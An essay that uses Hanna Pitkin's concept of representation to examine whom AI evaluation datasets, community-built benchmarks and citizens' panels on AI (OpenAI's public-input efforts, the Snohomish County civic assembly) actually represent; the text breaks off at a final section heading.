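# Hanna Pitkin's Concept of Representation in AI Evaluations and Public Input

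## What Pitkin meant by representation

Political representation is the practice by which one person or body speaks, acts or stands for others who are absent. A member of parliament does this for voters, a lawyer for a client, and an ambassador for a state. Objects and samples can also represent, as a map represents a city, a flag a country, and a sample of a thousand people a whole population. In work on artificial intelligence (AI), developers call a set of test questions representative, companies and governments convene panels of citizens to speak for the public, and engineers build systems that decide or vote on a person's behalf. Whether any of these represents anybody depends on what representation is. Later discussion of that question usually starts from the account that the American political theorist Hanna Pitkin gave in *The Concept of Representation* (1967).

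Pitkin's account begins with the puzzle of how something can be present when it is literally absent. *Political Representation*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, takes from her the definition that to represent is to "make present again". Voters send someone to parliament because they cannot all go, and they are then supposed to be present in a chamber where none of them is sitting. Most people can accept that much, but they disagree about how representation makes the absent present. The definition cannot settle this, because a city is present on a map in a quite different way from the way a litigant is present through an attorney.

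Pitkin (1931–2023) was born in Berlin to a family of Jewish origin that emigrated to Los Angeles when she was six. She finished her doctorate at Berkeley in 1961 and joined the faculty there in 1966. Mathiowetz (2016), in *Hanna Fenichel Pitkin and the Dilemmas of Political Thinking*, treats her use of ordinary language as central to her importance, because she looked at how people already use a word and kept its difficulties in view, where other theorists settled them by stipulating a definition. *The Concept of Representation* opens by defending this method on the ground that words are the social scientist's tools. She compared the concept to a convoluted structure in a dark enclosure, which theorists have photographed by flash from different angles. Each photograph is accurate from where the photographer stood, but it is a mistake to take any one of them for the whole structure.

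One example can illustrate all of Pitkin's views of representation. The boiler has failed in a block of sixty rented flats, the landlord refuses to meet sixty households, and one tenant talks to him for all of them. What makes her their representative?

### Authorization and accountability

One answer is that the tenants chose her. The classic version comes from the English philosopher Thomas Hobbes, who treated representation as a question of who owns an action in the chapter *Of Persons, Authors, and Things Personated* of *Leviathan* (1651). An "actor" is someone whose words and deeds belong to another person, the "author". Authority is the right to do an act, and an author can pass that right to an actor. Hobbes concludes that a covenant the actor makes with authority binds the author as fully as if the author had made it. If the tenants authorize their spokesperson to settle with the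 landlord and she accepts a rent rise in exchange for a new boiler, they have agreed to the rent rise.

For Hobbes, an actor binds the author only within the limits of the commission, and anyone who bargains with an actor without knowing the commission does so at their own risk. A crowd becomes one person only when a single representative acts for it with every member's consent. If the members give authority "without stint", each is the author of everything the representative does. A hospital or a bridge can also have a representative, but neither can be an author, so the authority must come from whoever owns or governs it.

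Pitkin calls this view formalistic because it defines representation by an arrangement that exists before the representative has done anything. The only test is whether she holds the position rightfully, not how she fills it. Limiting her commission does not change this, because the limits only determine which acts the tenants own. Within those limits, a spokesperson who sleeps through the meeting represents the tenants as completely as one who gets a date for the repair.

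Other formalistic theorists define representation by how the relationship ends. For them, a representative is someone who must eventually answer to the represented, and whom they can punish or remove. The spokesperson counts as one because the tenants vote again next spring. This view is appealing because people who expect to be held to account have a motive to behave well. But the definition requires nothing more, so a diligent spokesperson and an idle one are equally representatives as long as both face the vote. Pitkin objects, in a line that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, that theorists of this kind set no limits on what a representative does and no standards for judging it.

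Pitkin considered accountability a minor strand of the literature and gave it too little attention. The theorist Jane Mansbridge later distinguished accountability as explaining what one has done from accountability as facing punishment for it. A spokesperson who pins a weekly report to the stairwell wall is accountable in the first sense even if nobody can remove her.

### Likeness and symbols

Suppose that nobody voted, and the landlord deals with one tenant because she is typical of the others, with the same lease, the same cold radiators and much the same income. Pitkin calls this descriptive representation, which means standing for others by being like them. Its models are the map, the mirror and the sample. A descriptive representative is judged by how accurately she resembles the people she stands for.

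A likeness can be accurate in some respects and not in others. The spokesperson may match her neighbours in income but differ from them in age, or in how long she means to stay, and somebody has to decide which of these matters when the issue is a boiler. Pitkin's main objection is that a likeness only provides information about people who are absent. A landlord can learn from a typical tenant what the flats are like in January, but being typical does not oblige the spokesperson to do anything for the other tenants, or equip her to do it well. In a passage quoted in Saward's *The Representative Claim* (2006), Pitkin wrote that in politics too, this sort of representing is "not an 'acting for' but a giving of information about" the people. It also fits badly with accountability, because people can answer for their actions but hardly for characteristics such as their age.

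Symbolic representation depends on what people accept as standing for them. A flag does not look like a country, and a monarch may have little in common with the subjects, but each stands for the nation because people see it that way. The tenants' spokesperson represents them in this sense to the extent that they accept her and feel that she is their voice, whoever chose her and whatever she is like.

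Pitkin worried about how symbols gain acceptance. People accept a symbol mostly out of habit, ceremony and feeling, and seldom for reasons that somebody else could check, so a leader who controls the ceremony can manufacture the acceptance. Her extreme case was fascist theory, in which the leader brings the followers' will into line with the leader's own and the resulting match passes for representation. In a block of flats, the landlord could quietly pay for the summer party at which the tenants' spokesperson gives her speech. The tenants' applause would be sincere, but an outsider could learn very little from it about whether she had done anything for them.

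### Acting for others

Pitkin used the term "substantive representation" for a kind of representing in which the represented are present in what the representative does. All the views so far place them instead in the arrangement before or after she acts, in her features, or in the way people regard her.

Pitkin rejects the obvious rule that a representative should act as the represented would have acted. In her example, she attends a business conference on finance for a man called Jones, who sent her because he is bad with figures. If she asks herself what Jones would do when a decision is needed, she finds that he would throw up his hands and probably choose wrongly, which is not what she was sent to do for him. The rule makes even less sense when a representative acts for many people. A member of parliament can perhaps vote as most constituents would, but nobody can bargain or deliberate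 as several hundred thousand people would.

If representing people doesn't mean imitating them, it could mean doing what they want or doing what is good for them. Pitkin's definition includes both: a representative acts "in the interest of the represented" and does so "in a manner responsive to them" (p. 209). The first half concerns what the representative does, and the second how she does it. A tenants' spokesperson who gets the boiler repaired has met the first condition. But if the tenants had told her that the leaking roof mattered more and she had refused to listen, she would have failed the second. If the landlord repairs the boiler because a city inspector happened to call, the tenants benefit without anyone having represented them.

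### Delegate or trustee

What people want can differ from what is good for them, and theorists have argued for centuries about what a representative should do when it does. Pitkin called this argument the mandate-independence controversy. A delegate does what the represented say they want, while a trustee follows their own judgment of what is good for the represented or for the whole. Pitkin laid out a range of positions between the two. At the delegate end, the representative acts only on explicit instructions. A milder position allows some discretion but requires consultation before anything new or controversial. A still milder one lets the representative guess at constituents' wishes until they send instructions. Near the trustee end, the representative is bound only by campaign promises. At the very end, constituents have no right even to ask for promises.

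Burke's *Speech to the Electors of Bristol* is the best-known speech that defends the trustee view. He gave it on 3 November 1774, just after winning his seat. His fellow member had told the voters that he should be bound by their instructions. Burke disagreed. He said that a representative should give constituents' wishes "great weight" and put their interest before his own, but that he owes them his judgment as well as his industry, and that he "betrays, instead of serving" them if he gives up that judgment for their opinion. Burke argued that legislation is a matter of reason, not will. Under binding instructions, he said, the decision comes before the discussion, and the people who decide may be three hundred miles from those who hear the arguments.

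Burke also claimed that parliament is the assembly of one nation with one interest, so the member for Bristol must oppose Bristol's interest whenever it plainly conflicts with the good of the rest. Andrew Rehfeld later insisted that whose judgment a representative uses and whose good he aims at are separate matters. Burke's voters were not persuaded. According to an editor's account printed with his speech, he went against their wishes so often that he could not have won in 1780, and he withdrew from the poll and took a safe seat from a patron. The editor thinks Burke may well have been right on the issues. Formal accountability worked as designed in Bristol, but it did not settle which side had the better judgment.

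Pitkin particularly objected to the idea of interest behind Burke's speech. Burke thought of interests as few, fixed, mostly economic and "unattached", meaning that there was a trading interest apart from the interests of any traders. In his view, Birmingham was represented in parliament even though it elected nobody, because Bristol sent members and shared the trading interest. He thought a wise elite could discover such interests by reasoning. But if an interest belongs to nobody in particular, no particular person is entitled to say that the elite has misread it. Pitkin's definition refers to the interest *of the represented*, so it gives the people concerned standing to object, which Burke's theory largely denies them.

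Pitkin argues that, insofar as the dispute between mandate and independence is about what representation means, "both sides are right". Defenders of independence are right that a representative must really act. A tenant who only carries the neighbours' votes downstairs in an envelope is a messenger. Defenders of the mandate are right that the represented must somehow be acting through their representative, which is impossible if the representative constantly does what they oppose. Andeweg and Thomassen (2005), in *Modes of Political Representation*, read Pitkin as saying that there is no longer any representation at either extreme.

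Between the extremes, Pitkin required that the represented be people whom one can conceive of as acting and judging for themselves. Hobbes allowed a guardian to represent a child or a madman, but in Pitkin's substantive sense a guardian who simply takes care of someone helpless is not representing them. The representative need not wait for the wishes of the represented or obey each of them, but those wishes must be "potentially there and potentially relevant". The representative should not normally act against them, and when a conflict does occur, the representative must explain it in terms of the interest of the represented.

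Suppose the tenants want to stop paying rent until the boiler works, but their spokesperson has read the lease and believes the landlord could evict them after two missed payments. A strict delegate would announce the strike anyway, while a strict trustee would refuse, perhaps without telling them. On Pitkin's account, the spokesperson may refuse if she tells the tenants about the eviction clause and listens to their reply. She could not justify refusing by saying that the landlord has always been pleasant to her. If she overrides them month after month without a reason based on their interests, she has stopped representing them, even though she is still their elected spokesperson and may still have their support.

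Pitkin meant these conditions only as outer limits. Where someone stands within them depends on what she called metapolitics, their general ideas about political questions and about the relative capacities of rulers and ruled. Someone who thinks political questions have correct answers that experts can find will lean towards independence, while someone who thinks they depend on preference will lean towards the mandate.

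Working politicians also seem to work within the limits. Andeweg and Thomassen report interviews with Dutch members of parliament, roughly 130 to 140 in each round, about whether a member should follow their own judgment or the views of the party's voters. In 1972, 71 percent chose their own judgment and 22 percent said that it depends. By 2001, each of these answers drew 40 percent, and some members who did pick a side complained that the question was wrong. A survey cannot settle what a word means, and the change since 1972 may have more to do with Dutch party politics than with the concept. Still, it would be odd for so many representatives to resist the choice if representing simply meant doing one or the other.

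Two objections to her answer have some merit. An earlier edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry criticizes Pitkin for never saying how to identify people's objective interests, and for instead judging representatives by the reasons they give for going against people's preferences. This is a problem for anyone who wants to measure good representation. It matters less for a test that requires explanations, since the tenants can assess a warning about eviction without first agreeing on a theory of interests.

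Saward makes a deeper criticism. He argues that Pitkin treats the represented as given, with interests ready to be read, when in practice representatives portray the people they speak for, and always selectively. A spokesperson who tells the landlord that the block is full of families with small children has left out the students who would accept a colder flat for lower rent. Saward seems right, and this makes "the interest of the tenants" less definite than Pitkin's definition suggests. But he also holds that the people portrayed can always dispute the portrait, and a representative who takes such disputes seriously is doing much of what Pitkin meant by being responsive.

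Pitkin's last step was to test the system rather than the individual. According to the abstract of *Political Representation*, a translation of her concluding chapter, political representation is a feature of the whole system, which has to make responsiveness possible. One considerate spokesperson is not enough if the tenants never meet and have no way to tell her that she has got them wrong.

Put to a particular case, Pitkin's views turn into questions, and a yes to one of them does not carry over to the next.

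1. Who authorized it, and to do what?
2. To whom does it answer, and what can they do if they are dissatisfied?
3. Whom does it resemble, and in which respects?
4. Who accepts it as standing for them, and how did they come to accept it?
5. Does it act in their interest, and does it respond to them, with reasons when it goes against their wishes?

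## Whom does an AI test dataset represent?

An evaluation dataset is a set of items developers use to measure an AI system's performance. For a system that detects hate speech, the items are posts that people have already labelled as hateful or harmless, and the score is the share of labels the system gets right. Nobody can test a system on everything people will write, so the items have to stand for the rest and, less directly, for the people who write it. In *Representation in AI Evaluations* (2023), Bergman, Hendricks and colleagues, most of them at the AI company DeepMind, asked what would make such a dataset representative.

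The paper draws little on Pitkin. It cites her "four views of representation" once, as classic scholarship, alongside the philosopher Philip Pettit's division of representation into the one who represents, the one represented and the connection between them. Much later, it describes a fuller kind of representation that would include the political sense, in which people "hold sovereign control" as well as appear in the data. Its starting definition, making present something absent, resembles Pitkin's but comes from an Oxford reference work. The paper's framework is not organized around her typology, so readers who want to know how a dataset fares on authorization or responsiveness have to raise those questions themselves.

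Chasalow and Levy (2021), in *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning*, place "representativeness" under what Pitkin called descriptive representation, or standing for others by being like them, and note how close this is to a statistical sample. They argue that the word usually needs clarification because it can mean typical, proportionate or inclusive. Because it sounds both scientific and democratic, people may also assume that a good sample gives a population a say. Likeness also competes with other reasons for letting one person speak for another, such as knowledge or authorization.

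Their example comes from American farming. In 1862 the *American Agriculturist* asked its readers in every town to select a man of good judgement to estimate the local crops, and the new US Department of Agriculture soon adopted the method. These crop reporters were valuable because they differed from their neighbours in knowing more. By the 1920s the estimates had proved inaccurate, partly because neighbours misled the reporters, and farmers began to report only on their own farms. It now mattered whether the farmers who replied resembled the rest. The eventual solution was probability sampling, which selects respondents by chance. Farmers had no say in whether they were selected, though they could refuse to answer, and the New Deal government wanted the figures more for its own planning than for farmers' use. In Pitkin's terms, the crop reporter had at least a weak authorization from the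 neighbours, while the sampled farmer had only likeness, which is also where most evaluation datasets start.

### Representative of what, and of whom

When someone calls a dataset representative, Bergman and colleagues ask what it represents and whom it represents. They imagine a system that must detect hate speech in Portuguese worldwide. The "what" is the ways people use hateful language in Portuguese, and the "whom" is the communities that speak Portuguese, in Brazil, Portugal, Angola and Mozambique but also in places such as Venezuela and the United States.

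A common way to build a test for this system would be to scrape Portuguese posts from the web and take a random sample. Random sampling suits an opinion poll, where the aim is to learn about the population as a whole. Here, most of the sampled posts would be Brazilian, use common phrases, and come from people rich enough to be online. A system could do well on this test and still fail on other kinds of posts. For example, *bicha* is a slur in Brazil but an ordinary word for a queue in Portugal, so the system might delete a complaint about the wait at a Lisbon post office.

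To learn what was standard practice, Bergman and colleagues read 32 papers from the 2022 datasets track of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. They picked a fifth of the accepted papers at random and added the prize winner. Of these papers, 34 percent built on existing datasets and 31 percent collected web data. A quarter made claims about diversity and an eighth about representation, but only three papers explicitly considered groups of people. An appendix lists the share that tried to sample by group as 6 percent, which would be two papers. The survey is small. It also probably overstates the neglect somewhat, because it includes benchmarks for things like protein sequences, where human groups are barely relevant.

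One remedy is to sample by group. The developer decides which communities matter and collects items from each. Equal numbers do not guarantee equal coverage, since forty near-identical insults from Mozambique cover less than forty different ones. Another remedy is to sample by domain. The developer works out what kinds of case can occur and includes each kind. CheckList, a set of tests for language software, did this with a good knowledge of linguistics and exposed previously unknown bugs. But CheckList did not state that it covered only English, or consider whose English it was.

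"Subject-domain representation", a term from Bergman and colleagues, requires a dataset to cover the range of cases that arise in each group. The "subjects" are the people whose words, faces or experiences the data record, and they are often not the users. The user of a face-recognition system may be a police officer, while the subjects are the people in the database.

Subject-domain representation does not require the dataset to match the population's proportions. Bergman and colleagues imagine that experts found ten times as many distinct hateful words and phrases in Portugal as in Brazil. The dataset might then need ten times as many hateful examples from Portugal, although far fewer people live there.

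An invented example shows what a proportionate-looking dataset can hide. A Portuguese test has 1,000 items, and the system's results are as follows. The 95 percent margin of error is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the accuracy and n is the number of items.

| Variety of Portuguese | Items | Accuracy | Correct | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazilian | 900 | 95% | 855 | ±1.4 points |
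| From Portugal | 60 | 70% | 42 | ±12 points |
| African | 40 | 60% | 24 | ±15 points |
| All | 1,000 | 92.1% | 921 | ±1.7 points |

The headline accuracy is 92.1 percent, but the accuracy on African Portuguese could be anywhere from about 45 to 75 percent. Narrowing that range to plus or minus five points would take about 370 African items. Suppose the next version scores 96 percent on Brazilian posts and only 40 percent on African ones. The headline would rise to 92.2 percent even though the system would get most African posts wrong.

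Giving the three varieties equal weight would have lowered the original headline figure to 75 percent, which would at least have signaled a problem. It would not make the African figure any more certain, because that figure would still be based on only 40 posts. Bergman and colleagues compare heavy reweighting to tokenism, since it in effect copies the few existing examples without adding the missing diversity.

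### Likeness without a representative

A well-built dataset can resemble the people it is meant to represent, but it does poorly by Pitkin's other criteria. The people whose posts are in it did not authorize it to stand for them, and many have probably never heard of it. They cannot dismiss it or get an explanation from it. Researchers may come to accept a famous benchmark as standing for "Portuguese speakers", which is a little like symbolic representation, except that the people who use the scores accept it, rather than the speakers. A dataset also cannot act in anyone's interest. Only the people who build it, or who decide what to do about a bad score, can do that.

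Pitkin objected that descriptive representation only gives information about absent people, but this matters less for a test dataset, because a test is meant to give information. That information can also benefit the people it describes. The researchers Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru collected photographs of members of parliaments around the world and used them to show that commercial face-analysis systems did worse on people with darker skin. A later audit found that the gaps between groups had narrowed at the companies whose systems they had tested. People who looked like those in the photographs benefited, but if anyone represented them, it was Buolamwini and Gebru, not the dataset.

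Problems arise when someone treats information about people as settling what they are owed. In the 1880s, American life insurers paid Black customers two-thirds of the benefit that white customers received for the same premium, and cited the 1870 census and other data to show that Black Americans died younger. As Chasalow and Levy recount, activists replied that figures from so soon after slavery could not stand for a free future, and that equal treatment was a right regardless of the figures. The insurers' data may well have been accurate. People had to make the objection, and they won by getting Northern states to pass anti-discrimination laws.

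*Should Blacks Represent Blacks and Women Represent Women?* (Mansbridge, 1999) distinguishes proportional descriptive representation, in which a whole assembly mirrors the population, from a selective kind, in which the rules add members of particular groups that elections underrepresent. Subject-domain sampling is closer to the selective kind, but adding items to a dataset is less of a problem for other groups than adding seats to a parliament. Extra seats for one group reduce the voting power of the others, whereas extra items from Mozambique don't disadvantage Brazilians as long as the developer reports a score for each group and keeps enough Brazilian items. If the developer publishes only an average in which every item counts equally, the 900 Brazilian items in the invented test carry 90% of the weight.

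Mansbridge defended likeness in particular circumstances. When a group mistrusts outsiders, or its interests are "uncrystallized", meaning that nobody has yet turned them into clear positions, representatives from the group communicate better with its members and bring relevant experience to the debate. When a group has a history of subordination, or sees the government as illegitimate, having its own members in office shows that they can rule and strengthens the group's attachment to the political system.

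Hardly any of this applies when the representative is a row of data. People in Maputo can't talk to a row or see it as a fellow citizen in power. The argument from experience still partly applies, because a Mozambican's post can contain knowledge that a developer in California lacks, but that knowledge is only as recent as the post. Likeness was supposed to help on uncrystallized issues because a legislator with the right experience can respond to something nobody foresaw, whereas an old post is no help with a slur that appeared last month. Mansbridge's *Contingent Yes Revisited* discusses later work that emphasizes the experiences representatives share with constituents rather than only their visible characteristics. Balancing a dataset by skin tone or country matches visible characteristics at best.

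A dataset can also resemble a community in its language but not in its opinions, because the people who label the items are often not the people who wrote them. If five people in Lisbon label forty Mozambican posts, the dataset resembles Mozambique in its language, but its labels reflect judgements made in Lisbon.

### The bare minimum

Bergman and colleagues acknowledge that even a good dataset achieves little. Collecting people's words or faces usually requires observing them, and some communities would rather stay out. Others already appear too often. Predictive policing systems in the United States, for example, over-represent African Americans, who have no meaningful power over how those systems work.

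General-purpose models have no fixed domain or public, so a developer has no list of groups and cases to sample from. Bergman and colleagues think it is probably infeasible to build anything close to a representative evaluation for them. This seriously limits the framework, since today's best-known chatbots run on such models. The framework can still be used for a narrower application, such as a chatbot that answers health questions in Kannada.

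Their last worry is about power. A better test mostly serves whoever owns the product, and it leaves open whether the people affected want the product at all. They borrow from Sherry Arnstein, whose ladder of citizen participation (1969) ran from manipulation at the bottom to citizen control at the top. A "ladder of representation" could start at exclusion and tokenism, rise through careful inclusion of a community, and end with the community's sovereignty and control. On such a ladder, they write, representation as data in an evaluation is "the bare-minimum". Pitkin's distinctions suggest that the lower rungs measure how well the data resemble people, while the upper ones measure who decides, so better sampling cannot move a community from the lower rungs to the upper ones.

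### Communities that help define the test

Several projects from 2025 and 2026 have tried to let communities make some of the decisions. For *The Case for "Thick Evaluations" of Cultural Representation in AI*, Qadri, Díaz and colleagues (2025) held workshops with 37 people in Sri Lanka, Pakistan and India. The participants wrote prompts for an image generator and judged the pictures of their own cultures, and the researchers deliberately left "good" and "representation" undefined. Factual accuracy was only one of five things the participants cared about. The other four were what was missing, whether details belonged to their particular subculture, whether the parts of a scene fitted together, and what a picture implied about them.

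Participants did not always agree. In Pakistan, one participant defended showing women in traditional clothes rather than "a small minority of women", and another replied that one picture in four could show a woman from a modern society. This supports Saward's point that nobody can simply observe what the represented are like. In *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics*, Johnson, Sudharsan and colleagues (2026) similarly observe that even when several depictions are accurate, a community may still want to choose among them. Collecting a larger sample would not settle that choice.

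For *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up*, Hamna, Bhat and colleagues (2025) interviewed five civil-society organizations in India about what people ask health chatbots and what a good answer looks like. Fifteen paid data workers then wrote 810 questions in Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam, including one about whether eating papaya leaves helps with dengue. Native speakers rated three models' answers, as did two language models. The correlation between human and machine ratings was only about 0.13, compared with 0.40 between the two machines, so a developer who used only machine judges would have lost most of what the speakers contributed.

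The organizations influenced the topics and the scoring, which is much more than being sampled. But they worked unpaid, and they told the researchers that their views were no substitute for those of actual users. They also wanted a chatbot to begin by asking for missing details, but the test allowed only one question and one answer, and none of the four final scoring criteria covers asking for details. The question writers also only partly resembled the people they represented, as they were all between 19 and 36, although one topic was care for the elderly.

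The weight such judgements should have depends on the raters' role. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) distinguishes three roles in training, where developers use people's ratings to shape a model's behaviour, but the distinctions also apply to tests. Raters may simply extend the developers' own views to new cases. They may provide evidence, whose weight depends on how likely it is to be right. Or they may have authority, so that their decision gives developers a reason to act even if the developers disagree. Coyne thinks this authority requires a random or representative group of raters, and probably also that the developers agree to be bound by the decision.

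*Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026) uses the authority model for a test. Three disability organizations, two in Kenya and one in the United States, each built a library of 400 photographs showing how their members wanted to appear. One designated person per organization then rated AI-generated images, and the researchers trained a model, the "community scorer", to predict those ratings. At one Kenyan organization for people with vision impairments, that person first held a workshop with 16 people and consulted more than 50 others over three months.

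The scorers agreed with the leads' ratings significantly better than the same model did without the training. They also beat the best existing metric in all three communities, but the difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. When used as filters, they let through 20 to 50 percent of the images the leads considered bad, while the model without the training let through nearly all of them.

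Coyne has a representative group in mind, not a single lead, and he finds it implausible that a lone annotator has authority merely by being an annotator. Pitkin would probably be more sympathetic, since a lead who has spent three months listening to members is more responsive than a random sample of strangers who never meet. But the lead has to stay responsive. When the Kenyan lead rated some of the images again six months later, the new ratings agreed only moderately with the earlier ones, apparently because the lead had become more critical. A scorer trained on the earlier ratings would not reflect this change.

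*A Cross Community Agenda for Speech AI* (2026) proposes making such work routine by pairing every aggregate metric with at least one evaluation in which affected communities decide what counts as success. That would give them a say over the test, but not over what happens after a bad result. The three disability organizations have power over their own data because they control who can use their photograph libraries, but a company whose image generator scores badly with those libraries can still ignore the score.

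## Do citizens' panels on AI speak for the public?

Unlike a row of data, members of a panel can ask what a question means, change their minds, and object when someone describes them badly. So a company or government that asks ordinary people how AI should behave could in principle get more than a likeness of the public. How much more depends largely on who convenes the panel and what they have promised to do with its answer. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, and Snohomish County in Washington State made very different promises.

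### OpenAI's public input

In May 2023 OpenAI offered ten grants of $100,000 for experiments in "democratic" ways of setting rules for AI. Its announcement, *Democratic inputs to AI* (2023), defined a democratic process as one in which a broadly representative group of people exchange opinions, deliberate and "ultimately decide on an outcome". But OpenAI did not intend the results to bind it for the time being.

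Each team had to involve at least 500 people. The suggested questions were about how models behave, such as when an assistant may give medical advice. OpenAI acknowledged that the public could also deliberate about economic impact and who benefits from AI, but the grants did not cover those topics. OpenAI also said that better processes mattered more than the specific answers. Nearly 1,000 applicants competed for the ten grants, according to OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024).

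Two years later, OpenAI collected views on its Model Spec, a public document describing how it wants its models to behave. For *Collective alignment* (2025), it recruited about 1,000 people living in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. All had to read English. The pool varied in age, education and use of AI, but OpenAI does not describe choosing anyone by lot, so this was not sortition.

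Each participant saw between 5 and 20 prompts that OpenAI had chosen, ranked four possible answers to each, and explained the ranking. Participants did not review the Spec itself. A reasoning model ranked the same answers by applying the Spec, and people agreed with it about 80 percent of the time. The disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. A researcher, and separately an AI model, turned the disagreements into proposed changes to the Spec. OpenAI's internal reviewers then adopted some, postponed others, and rejected the rest for reasons of principle or feasibility.

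A person's preference for one answer over another is weak evidence that the public wants a particular rule. Someone may prefer a frank answer to a sexual question without wanting a rule that lets a model give it to children. OpenAI acknowledges that participants did not weigh such trade-offs and that it never checked the final proposals with them. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), a later dataset from OpenAI, pairs contested prompts with explicit criteria so that researchers can see why a crowd preferred an answer. This should make it safer to infer rules from preferences, but it gives the crowd no more control. OpenAI still decides when and how to revise the Spec, and in October 2026 it reorganized the guidance around five values (OpenAI, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*).

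### The Snohomish County assembly

Snohomish County has about 870,000 residents and an elected council. In July 2025 the council voted 3–1 to have a civic assembly help write rules for the county's own use of AI, according to The Herald's *Help the county write rules for AI's robots* (2026). Civic Genius, a programme of the nonprofit National Civic League, ran the assembly with money from five foundations. Mehr Demokratie's *Civic Assembly develops AI guidelines for local government* reports that the council agreed in advance to receive and respond to the proposals.

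According to the National Civic League's *Snohomish County Civic Assembly on AI*, Civic Genius mailed 15,000 letters to randomly chosen addresses. It also delivered about 250 letters by hand to social service organizations and care providers, to reach people without a permanent address. It then used software to select a representative group of 40 by sortition (random selection), with quotas for traits such as age, gender, race and place of residence. Members received $500 for about 40 hours of work over three weekends.

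New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI* reports that 40 members deliberated, but Greene Barrett's *A New Way to Hear from the Public* reports that the organizers selected 40, 32 came on the first day, and 29 helped make the final recommendations. The members heard from academics, a former prime minister of Norway and the head of Civic Marketplace, the company that sponsored Greene Barrett's article. They then drafted more than 50 proposals and voted anonymously. A proposal needed 80 percent support. If all 29 members voted, that meant 24 votes, so six members could block it.

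Thirty-five proposals passed. Members wanted humans to make the final decisions, the county to tell residents when they are dealing with AI, and a new oversight board to include community members alongside experts and county staff. The only proposal that won every vote would allow the county to use AI only where it is the best solution to the problem, considering factors such as accuracy and accountability.

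The members could not make law. Jared Mead, one of the two councillors who championed the assembly, said that the council probably could not adopt everything but that he would be disappointed if it filed the proposals away (Sanford, 2026, *Citizens work together to come up with their county's AI policies*). The council received the final report on 8 July 2026, and news coverage so far has not reported a vote on the proposals.

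The members also did not choose their question. One of them, Jessica Rhodes, complained to Sanford that the organizers were "very dismissive about our environmental concerns" and kept steering people back to the subject. Jillian Youngblood, who directs Civic Genius, replied that the assembly had to answer the question the council wanted guidance on. That is a fair reason to keep a discussion on topic, but this limit makes the members' silence on other topics poor evidence that residents don't care about them.

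### A balanced panel of unusual people

Drawing names by lot does not remove every bias, because organizers can only draw from people who agree to take part. In a hypothetical county, half of the adults are under 45, and one person in five in each age group is keen on civic affairs. Keen people accept an invitation 10 percent of the time, and everyone else 1 percent. The organizers send 15,000 letters, then draw 40 members from the volunteers, 20 from each age group.

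| | Keen | Everyone else | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letters | 3,000 | 12,000 | 15,000 |
| Volunteers | 300 | 120 | 420 |
| Expected seats on the panel | 28.6 | 11.4 | 40 |
| Seats in a true cross-section | 8 | 32 | 40 |
| Share who want strict limits on AI | 70% | 40% | 46% of the county, 61% of the panel |

This panel matches the census exactly on age, yet an opinion held by a minority of the county is held by a clear majority of the panel. If a share k of the population is keen, and keen people accept invitations at rate a while everyone else accepts at rate b, the keen share of the volunteers is ka / (ka + (1 − k)b). An age quota does not change that share when both age groups have the same mix of keen and reluctant people.

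Paying participants reduces the overrepresentation of keen people. If a stipend raised the acceptance rate among everyone else to 3 percent, keen people would hold about 18 seats instead of 29. Organizers can also set quotas for attitudes to AI, but only for attitudes they think to ask about. Civic Genius worked harder on this problem than most conveners do, but it is hard to say how much bias remained. OpenAI acknowledges that its survey's English requirement and other criteria also introduced selection bias.

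### Information without authority

The political scientist Henry Farrell would object to the panels that AI companies favour even if recruitment were perfect. In *The AI democracy debate is weirdly narrow*, a 2025 post in the newsletter Programmable Mutter, he applies Pitkin's account of descriptive representation to these panels. OpenAI's announcements do not cite Pitkin, so this reading is Farrell's.

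Farrell starts from the fact that such panels get their standing from resembling the public, and resemblance, in Pitkin's words, "entails neither authorization nor accountability". If OpenAI gathers a representative group to discuss how a model should treat disputed views, the public has not asked the group to act for it, and the group does not report back to it. The group will probably have dissolved by the time anyone objects to its conclusions. Its job ends once it has given its information, so the company can ignore whatever is inconvenient.

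Farrell doesn't think this is all for show, since he has met many sincere people in the field. He suspects that panels appeal to engineers because engineers routinely compress large, complicated things into small, usable models. But he notes that companies seek public input on questions they find a nuisance, not on who decides when to release a model or who gets the money.

Critics of participatory AI had made related points earlier. In *Participation Is Not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (2020), Mona Sloane and colleagues warned against "participation-washing", in which a project takes credit for involving people without giving them influence. Abeba Birhane and colleagues cautioned in *Power to the People?* (2022) that participation can serve its organizers more than its participants. OpenAI's 2023 announcement listed participation washing among the things that can undermine a democratic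 process, but the problem remained because the company kept the final decision.

A lack of information about public opinion is also unlikely to be what keeps the public out. Politicians can learn what people want from polls, without convening a panel. Austin (2026), in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, cites a poll in which 57 percent of Americans favoured immediate federal regulation of AI and 63 percent favoured a pause in AI development and data-centre construction while safeguards are put in place.

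Farrell and Hahrie Han, another political scientist, argue for paying more attention to lasting, organized publics: parties, movements and associations whose members share a problem and keep dealing with one another. Their examples include the fight over the formula that allocates donated kidneys in the United States, which David Robinson describes in *Voices in the Code* (2022). Doctors and scientists dominated the debate at first, but patients and donor families forced their way in. It took a decade to reach a compromise that most of them could accept. People who expect to meet again have a reason to bargain and keep their promises. Members of a panel that disbands after three weekends cannot punish anyone for ignoring them.

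Pitkin herself later raised a similar worry in her 2004 lecture *Representation and Democracy*, where she said that representation had tended to replace democracy rather than serve it, leaving most citizens passive. Her remedy was to base large-scale representation on lively local participation. In Snohomish County, 29 people had a little of that kind of participation.

Organized publics also have a representation problem. Mackey Guenther, who helped run the discussions in Snohomish County, had previously collected public feedback on housing for a nearby city. He told Sanford that such processes attract people who are already engaged with local government. A lottery can reach residents who belong to no group that speaks for them, so an assembly seems more useful as a supplement to organized groups than as a rival.

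### What a good panel can claim

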